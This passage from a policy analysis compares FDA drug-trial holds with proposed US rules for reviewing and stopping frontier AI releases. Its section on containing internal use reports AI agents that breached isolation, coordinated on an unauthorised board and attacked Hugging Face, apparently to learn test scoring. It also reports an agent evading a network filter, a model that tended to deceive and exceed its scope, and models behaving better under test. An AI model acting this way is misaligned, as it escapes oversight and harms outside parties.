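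The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too pressing, the Secretary may skip the notice and must explain why in writing. The deadlines then run as follows, if the developer asks for a hearing on the last permitted day:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
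| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |

A developer that asked for a hearing on day 1 would get a decision by day 31, and the provisional order would end no later than seven days after the decision. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The developer would see all the information the order is based on.

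These protections are much stronger than the ones a drug sponsor has against a clinical hold. An emergency order would expire unless the Secretary made a new finding every 90 days, based on the facts at that time. The developer could also apply to have the order lifted at any time and would be entitled to an answer within 14 days.

The bill also has a serious flaw in how it handles missed deadlines. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order against similar conduct unless the facts are materially different. If officials missed day 45 or the date for renewing a final order, the Secretary would be unable to restore the order on the same evidence, even if everyone agreed that the model was still dangerous. By contrast, FDA can miss day 30 and still put the trial on hold on day 31. The bill could let the Secretary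 correct a missed deadline within a few days and still keep its protection against indefinite orders.

### What an order could restrict

An emergency order could apply to particular users, purposes or channels of access, or only while certain safeguards are missing. For example, it could stop a model from running code for anonymous customers while leaving it available to hospitals. Such an order resembles a partial hold, and the power to issue it would give an American regulator legal authority to impose most of the limits on users, functions and tools discussed earlier.

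The order would also have to state the criteria for lifting it and, where the developer could remove the danger, explain how. For the FDA, this duty comes only from its manuals. The FRONTIER Act would put it in the statute and require the Secretary to lift the order once the developer met the criteria.

An order could stop a model's development as well as its use. A clinical hold is narrower, because a drug company can continue its laboratory and animal work while FDA holds a trial. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it exempted them, later models trained largely on the first one's outputs. If modified versions were not covered, a developer could evade an order by retraining a model slightly and giving it a new name.

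The bill lacks the insufficient-information ground, so the Secretary couldn't stop a model merely because nobody had tested it properly. The main penalty for withholding information would be a fine of up to $1 million a day, while breaking an emergency order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day and, for wilful violations, ten years in prison. Some developers might find it cheaper to leave a dangerous capability untested than to discover it and risk an emergency order.

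### Who would do the testing

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would rely heavily on private testers called independent verification organisations, which the Commerce Department would license. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would count as "very large" and would have to hire one of these organisations. The organisation would report on the developer's safety practices at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

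Developers would choose and pay their own testers and could shop around for a permissive one, which is also the old objection to private review boards for drug trials. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat that a testing organisation would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. Private lawsuits would add little, since the organisation would be immune except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

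Smaller developers wouldn't need such an organisation. One of them could publish a model's weights and its safety report together. An emergency order an hour later would stop the company from distributing more copies but wouldn't affect those already downloaded.

Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. He is right about clearances where a test depends on classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks. But the NSA would see the model only around the time of release, while a verification organisation would follow the developer's work continuously and also examine its internal use of models.

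New Jersey 101.5 reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants all leading AI companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and that Anthropic plans to provide them with desks, badges and laptops. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, quickly promised the same. Evaluators inside a company could find a problem months before release, when it is easier to fix, but they would have no legal power to stop the release.

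The same disagreement divided Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar as they drafted another bill in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, the draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

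Reuters relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and one other person for its account of the draft, and the terms may have changed since. As reported, the government would decide first and the courts second. That resembles a clinical hold more than a waiting period, though Reuters doesn't give a deadline for the government's decision.

Another House proposal covers models that are already running. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the top AI companies to shut down or slow models it deemed too dangerous. The companies would have to build the technical means to comply. That requirement would be a useful addition to the FRONTIER Act, because a developer that had never practised a shutdown might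 need days to carry one out.

### Where the bills stood in December

None of these proposals could easily become law before the end of the year. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December.

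By 1 December it was no longer clear that the sponsors were working together. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The original bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers in areas such as safety disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan's version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

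Gottheimer's bill went to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees less than eight weeks before the end of the Congress. Bills that haven't passed by 3 January 2027 expire, and sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Thune will lose the majority leadership and Cruz the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. This makes their draft less likely to pass in its current form.

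The new majority may be more willing to let the government block models, but the election doesn't settle what form that power would take. Lau and colleagues report that a business group, the Leadership Now Project, has joined calls for authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Meanwhile, some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special House panel on AI because it would take work from them.

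### The proposals beside the IND rule

The table compares the IND with the June order and the three bills whose terms are clearest. For the FRONTIER Act, it covers only emergency orders.

| | IND | June 2026 order | American AI Security Act | Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Sponsor files before human testing | Developer volunteers a model | Release of a covered model or a substantially modified one | Deployment of an advanced system | Secretary acts, before or after release |
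| **Length** | 30 days; a hold has no limit | Up to 30 days | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 | No limit set | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 |
| **Effect of silence** | Trial may begin, but a held trial stays stopped | Developer may release | Developer may deploy | Unclear | The order lapses |
| **Grounds for a block** | Listed grounds, including unreasonable risk and missing information | None | NSA recommendations not carried out | Refusal to take part or supply information | Imminent catastrophic risk |
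| **Burden** | Sponsor supplies evidence; FDA must identify a ground | None | Developer gives access; NSA evaluates | Developer supplies material; department tests | Secretary must show adequate evidence |
| **Partial restriction** | Yes | Early access for chosen partners, by agreement | Not reported | None set out | Yes, by user, purpose or channel |
| **Route to release** | Complete response and FDA's permission | Developer's own decision | Carry out the recommendations | Take part in the programme | Meet the stated criteria, win a challenge or wait for the order to lapse |
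| **Publication** | FDA usually keeps holds confidential | Not required; the test is classified | Not reported | Report goes to the developer | Final orders, renewals and removals, with redactions |

The FRONTIER Act would make its final orders more public than drug law does. But the Secretary wouldn't have to publish provisional orders, so the public could go up to 45 days without an official explanation of why a model had become unavailable. Congressional committees would be notified within three days.

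The IND combines a short wait before the trial with a power to stop it later, and no AI proposal in the table clearly has both. Gottheimer's bill has the wait, but MeriTalk describes no power to withdraw a model after release. The FRONTIER Act has a power to stop a model later, but the government might not examine a model until after customers had started using it.

If Congress passed the two bills together to get both, they would conflict. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to that section. An NSA recommendation that delayed a release because of a biological weapons risk could therefore be unenforceable, and so could a future export letter issued for the same reason. The NSA bill would need to refer expressly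 to section 8 for its reviews to have any force against the most dangerous models.

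## Where the comparison between drug trials and AI release breaks down

Gottheimer's bill would in effect copy the IND's default for AI, letting a release go ahead if reviewers miss their deadline. The main objection concerns who would then bear the risk. An IND opens a small trial in which doctors watch consenting subjects for harm. A public AI release can reach millions of people at once and harm people who have never used the model.

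### Fifty volunteers and 800 million users

A typical Phase 1 trial might have 50 subjects. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, which is 16 million times as many. The number of users has probably grown since then.

Suppose that a drug and an AI model each seriously harm one user in a million. In a drug trial of 50 people, the chance that anyone gets hurt is about 1 in 20,000. If the model is released to 800 million users, it would hurt about 800 of them. A developer would need about three million testers for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, so testing the model on a small group first would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

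Developers can reduce the danger by releasing a model gradually. If 1 percent of users got it first, the expected number of injuries would fall from 800 to 8, and the developer might notice the problem before going further. But a gradual release works only if the harm appears quickly and the developer can see it.

The numbers look worse if the danger is misuse. Suppose one in ten million of a model's 800 million users carries out a cyberattack that would have been impossible without it. That makes 80 attackers. If each of them disables a hospital that serves 10,000 people, the attacks affect 800,000 people who never agreed to the risk. The users' consent doesn't protect these people, because it came from the attackers.

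An AI system in ordinary use can harm people who had no chance to accept its risks. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a memo based on a discussion among experts on drugs and AI, distinguishes the "users" who obtain an AI system from the "subjects" they use it on. For example, an employer can decide to accept the risks of a hiring tool, but an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects doesn't get to make that decision.

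A drug trial can usually begin if the FDA doesn't object within thirty days, but research on unconscious patients, who can't consent, needs the agency's explicit permission. By the same reasoning, an AI model that could seriously harm people who don't use it shouldn't be released just because a regulator hasn't objected.

The best reply to the objection about missing consent is that governments allow many products that endanger bystanders. American car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, even though cars kill pedestrians. Missing consent is therefore only one consideration, along with how bad the harm could be and whether the government could stop it once it began. A defective car kills people one crash at a time, and the regulator can order a recall. A model that helped somebody release a pathogen might do most of its damage before anyone traced the cause.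 The objection is therefore strong for the few models that might have such capabilities and weak for a routine chatbot update.

### Which AI event matches the first dose

The objection treats public release as the counterpart of the first human trial. But a developer's own staff normally use a model before selected outsiders do, and those outsiders often get it before the public. The case for a default-proceed rule differs at each of these points:

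| AI event | Who bears the risk | Consent and control | Case for default-proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees, and outsiders if the model reaches other systems | The developer can record everything and stop at once, but outsiders haven't consented | Good only if the developer can contain the model |
| Access for selected testers | The testers and anyone their work affects | Testers accept terms, and the developer can watch them and withdraw access | Strongest |
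| Public release of a hosted model | Millions of users, and people who don't use it | The developer can withdraw the model, but bystanders haven't consented | Weak for the most capable models |
| Publication of weights | Anyone | Nobody can monitor or recall every copy | Weakest |

Access for selected testers is the closest match to a Phase 1 trial. If a developer planned to give a model to 200 security researchers under contract and the government did not finish its review within 30 days, the researchers would get the model anyway, but the developer could close their accounts the next day. That risk is about as tolerable as starting a small drug trial before FDA has finished reading the file. The June executive order puts its review before the "trusted partners" get access.

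Releasing an AI model to the public is more like starting to sell a drug than starting to test it, and drug law prohibits sales until the FDA approves them. The precedent for letting a release proceed unless a regulator objects is therefore the old sixty-day rule for drug sales, which Congress abolished in 1962. That rule hadn't let thalidomide onto the market, but Congress no longer wanted to depend on a reviewer acting in time.

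Even if developers needed a reviewer's explicit approval to release a model, that approval would give less assurance than FDA approval to sell a drug. The FDA normally has years of results from human trials by the time it makes that decision, whereas an AI reviewer who first sees a model thirty days before launch has nothing comparable.

### Whether developers can contain internal use

A rule that lets internal use proceed by default would be easier to accept if the model could affect only the company testing it. Several incidents in 2026 show that developers can't yet assume that.

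In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

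The delay in tracing the attack is at least as worrying as the attack. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says it found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A drug trial would not count as well monitored if outsiders noticed an injury days before the investigators did.

Anthropic had this problem too. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic had misconfigured some evaluations, and that one of its models had produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Even a review before internal use might have come too late to prevent this, because the model was still in training.

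These cases don't show how often containment fails. Hacking tests require a model to attack things, so they are more likely to go wrong than most office work, and a developer can correct a badly configured test. But developers often give agents internet access on purpose in ordinary internal use. The damage so far has also been limited. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) noted in November that none of the incidents leading AI labs had recently disclosed had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

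Internal testing can also work as intended and lead a company to hold back its own release. Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟* reports that OpenAI postponed a new model after tests showed that it tended to deceive and to exceed the scope of its work. Similarly, drug sponsors often stop a trial before the FDA does.

A thirty-day wait before public release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack came from the company's own test. To prevent such an attack, a government would need rules on how developers test and use models before release. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed some in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay published on 30 November. According to the summary in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would have to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier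 model and again when they start using it internally. The authorities could stop training, internal use or public release if the risk to society was unacceptable.

Amodei also wants developers to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, so that human researchers have time to study the model first. The responsible agency could extend the wait, which implies that the developer could go ahead if the agency did nothing. This would be a default-proceed rule for one kind of internal use. Anthropic is trying out a voluntary version that lasts 14 days from the end of training, during which it will still use the model for security and safety research if it has confirmed that such use is safe. The experiment may show whether a wait disrupts the company's research, but it can't show whether a legal requirement would work, because the company is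 monitoring its own compliance.

### What an FDA depends on

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether drug regulation suits frontier models. Carpenter also wrote the account of the FDA's informal influence discussed earlier. The paper defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide what the firm may do next. The regulator needs the tests to know when to refuse a product, and its power to refuse makes firms test more carefully.

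They argue that this works for drugs because several conditions hold:

- The regulator can identify the product and the company responsible for it.
- Scientists know most of the harms to look for and can estimate how likely they are.
- The regulator can see whether a company has carried out the required tests.
- It is hard to develop and sell a drug in secret, partly because insurers normally pay only for recognised products.
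- The industry is small enough to watch.

Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions. Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing strict testing requirements and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They stress that neither obstacle makes approval regulation impossible.

The deeper difference is that the risks of AI are harder to estimate. If a drug damages the liver, doctors know how to detect the damage, what it leads to and roughly how often similar drugs cause it. Nobody can assign a probability to many of the dangers from AI, and some may not have occurred to anyone yet. Carpenter and Ezell compare attempts to find a model's flaws with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which missed the danger because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model might also behave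 better during a test than in actual use, a problem toxicologists don't face with drugs.

This argument is stronger against a certificate of safety than against a power to hold a release. The FDA can hold a trial for insufficient information without estimating the size of the danger. Similarly, a reviewer who found that an AI model could plan a serious cyberattack wouldn't need to know how many users would try one to justify a hold. A model that passes every test is a harder case, because it could still pose a danger nobody tested for. A power to stop the model after release would be more useful in that case than a longer wait.

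On enforcement, Carpenter and Ezell note that data centres may be able to detect unreported frontier training runs because these need so much computing power. Detection works less well for small organisations that modify an existing model. It also would not have helped with the 2026 test incidents, because everybody knew who the developers were.

Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from lighter rules before adopting stricter ones, as happened in drug regulation. The American drug law of 1906, for example, gave the government no power to block therapeutic drugs before sale. Carpenter also wrote in a preliminary draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that AI rules might be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. A thirty-day wait could be one of these lighter rules, because it would produce information about models without requiring the government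 to certify any of them. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge in the published paper that a catastrophe could happen before regulators have learned from the lighter rules.

### Published weights, many uses and frequent updates

Nobody can recall published weights, which is a persuasive reason to check a model before publication, but not to let the release go ahead by default if the reviewer misses the thirty-day deadline. A week after a missed deadline, the government could still order the developer to withdraw a hosted model, but an order to withdraw published weights would come too late.

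A model's weights are also dangerous before anyone publishes them. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug that fails in development sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will seize it for another use. A thief could copy an abandoned AI model and run it, and a hold on release would not prevent this. They ask whether the risk of theft means regulators should require approval for large training runs, or for operating the data centres where companies train and store models.

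A general-purpose model also differs from a drug because it has no intended use. The AI Now memo says the FDA's approach fits specific applications best, because testers can ask whether a tool for reading scans is safe and works for that purpose. It expresses doubt that anyone could list all the possible harms of a base model in advance, and suggests looking at how regulators handle risks to the whole financial system. The experts involved did not agree on every point in the memo.

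FDA faces part of this problem with medical devices that use generative AI. In August its device centre published a discussion paper on them, which Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes. Because nobody can test every possible input, the centre is considering an approach based on how clinicians qualify to practise. A device would first take tests of medical knowledge, communication and safe behaviour. The developer would then have to show that it performs well in real or realistic conditions, which could include running it alongside normal care without letting it affect the patient. The idea is early and doesn't commit FDA to anything, and it still depends on the device having a medical purpose.

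A Phase 1 hold mainly concerns whether a drug is dangerous, not whether it works, so an AI model's lack of an intended use matters less for a thirty-day hold than it seems. A reviewer could likewise check whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks without judging whether it writes good essays. This check would miss many harms, including the harm to the rejected job applicant, which a regulator could address better where employers use the system.

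Developers also change models much more often than companies change a drug. An AI law could avoid restarting the thirty-day wait at every update by copying the IND's lighter rules for amendments. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) reports that Senator Cassidy's draft PATIENT AI Act would let FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, which may speed up review. But it is hard to decide which updates are minor. A small update can give a model a new tool or weaken a safeguard, so a regulator that allowed every small change without close review could miss the dangerous ones.

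### Few models and no later approval

CDER received 1,960 new INDs in 2025, or about eight per working day. If ten AI developers each released four models a year that needed review, an AI office would receive 40, less than one a week, so it could assign far more reviewers to each model than FDA can assign to each IND.

A rule that lets applicants proceed if the office misses its deadline protects them from delays when the office is overloaded. An office with 40 files a year has less excuse for missing a deadline, so it would be reasonable to require a written answer for every model. But a small caseload doesn't guarantee a fast review. The office might have trouble hiring enough experts, and several developers might release models in the same two weeks.

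An AI office would also learn more slowly than the FDA. In fiscal 2013, CDER put 125 new INDs on hold, enough for its staff to see what sponsors commonly left out. If the AI office held 9 percent of 40 models a year, it would take about 35 years to reach 125 holds. Every decision would affect a well-known company, so officials would almost certainly know whom they were helping or hurting.

Allowing a drug trial to begin by default is also safer than allowing an AI release by default, because a sponsor whose trial begins on day 30 still needs FDA's permission to sell the drug, usually years later. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies also want to keep FDA's good opinion because their profits depend on approval of future products. An AI developer that released a model after day 30 would face no later approval. According to AI Now's memo, AI companies currently face no equivalent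 to FDA's control over market entry.

Frequent releases could replace some of this pressure, because a developer that misled reviewers in March might face them again in June, while a drug company could wait years for its next important decision. But that would matter only if the reviewers could delay the next model.

The FDA's record shows why its influence before approval matters. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. The AI Now memo calls approval before sale potentially the most powerful stage of regulation. If AI releases could go ahead unless a regulator objected, the regulator would therefore need a strong power to act afterwards, and the drug evidence gives little reason to expect that power to be easy to use.

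### The case for mandatory review

Supporters of mandatory review want quite different things, though several mention the FDA. *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, wants something close to marketing approval. According to Sky News Arabia, relaying a Business Insider article, Hinton notes that a company must convince the FDA that a drug is safe, which can cost up to about $1 billion. He regards such a process as the minimum for AI.

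Others want a more limited check. In May the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the government to screen new models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. A company whose model failed would have become ineligible for government contracts, according to CNA, an Asian news outlet. The government could impose that penalty without the power to stop a release, but a developer with enough private customers could ignore it. OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory rules, including evaluation gates before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

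The strongest argument on this side is the one already made against the June order, that a developer in a hurry can skip a voluntary review. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported that Gottheimer, at an event on 17 November, called it "very important" that the government look at models before developers deploy them. A developer knows its own model better than any regulator, but it also earns money from releasing it. Drug sponsors have the same conflict of interest, so the comparison holds up well here.

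Amodei's essay goes further than the draft bill his company had earlier shared with members of Congress. Baker Botts reports that the draft would let the government block a model only over a near-term risk of harm above the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The essay's proposal would let an official act when a risk was unacceptable to society, which could cover much more.

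Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that humans can't control. A thirty-day review before release would come too late if such a system is possible and its developer can't contain it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, rejects a ban because he thinks that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that authoritarian states must not build such systems first. Both positions treat developing models as a source of danger, which the comparison with drugs tends to hide.

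### Objections to approval and objections to a wait

Most critics of an "FDA for AI" attack marketing approval. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* states that the FDA first approved a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The article cites estimates that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year, and argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for approving bad drugs but not for holding back good ones.

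Those delays lasted years, so they are weak evidence against a thirty-day wait. But a month is a larger share of an AI model's life than of a drug's. Alan al-Qareh, an AI analyst quoted by Sky News Arabia, says new models make old ones obsolete within six months, and a thirty-day wait would take up about a sixth of that time.

The harm from a thirty-day wait depends on which developers have to wait. If all of them did, each model and its replacement would both arrive a month late, so the model would have just as long on the market. Users would always have models a month older than they could have been. This would be a real disadvantage, particularly for hospitals trying to repair security flaws, but the delay would stay at a month unless the wait also slowed research. If foreign rivals didn't wait, American developers would also lose customers. Carpenter and Ezell offer some reassurance,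 noting that European drug regulation gradually moved towards the stricter American standard.

Critics also fear that regulation favours large companies. AEI, a free-market think tank, warns about the cost of complying before release, and Out of Control argues that small firms can't survive long delays. This argument is convincing for a process that costs $1 billion, but much weaker for a thirty-day wait that exempts small firms. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a screening that would cover only companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. A start-up that relies on a large developer's model would still have to wait for it, along with everyone else.

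AEI's other main argument is that nobody can certify a model as safe, because developers can't predict or eliminate even ordinary errors. It thinks a certificate would create a false sense of security. A rule that lets a release proceed by default when the wait ends largely avoids this problem, because it doesn't certify the model. But the public could easily assume the model had passed a review, even if nobody had finished one. Tech Policy Press makes a similar complaint about giving the NSA early access, which shows only that an intelligence agency has seen the model.

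Some objections apply to a short wait almost as much as to full approval. *Out of Control* argues that requiring permission for a tool that produces speech could be an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication. A deadline would help but might not be enough. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a short, fixed period of restraint, prompt review by a court, and a censor who carries the burden of proof. It is unclear how far those requirements would apply to AI models. If they did, the FDA's holds would be a poor template because they have no time limit.

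Political misuse is the most serious objection to a hold. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) reports that the controls in the June export letter barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models even inside the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone, and the public version, Fable, was unavailable for weeks. Londoño complains that outsiders don't know what made the models too dangerous to use or what later made them safe enough.

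He opposes FDA-style approval too, but concedes that it has an established process, technical grounds and oversight by Congress, and thinks the White House's improvised approach may be worse. This is a strong argument for written rules, especially from someone who would prefer light regulation. When Trump cancelled the signing in May, a commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly argued that dropping a modest formal order wouldn't remove the government's opaque influence over AI companies.

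A statutory thirty-day hold would help only if the law also restrained the officials who used it. The IND rule restrains them somewhat, since the FDA can impose a hold only on grounds the rule lists, and a division director normally makes the decision. The FRONTIER Act would leave the decision to a cabinet secretary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants any attempt to restrict a model to be subject to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The IND rule is weak on these points because its holds are confidential and its appeals are open-ended.

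These protections could also conflict with the default that a release goes ahead after thirty days unless the government stops it. If the Commerce Department needed a judge's order to stop a model, as in Anthropic's draft, a reviewer who found a serious danger on day 29 would have one day to get the order. A law with both rules would need to let officials stop the release for a few days while the court decided.
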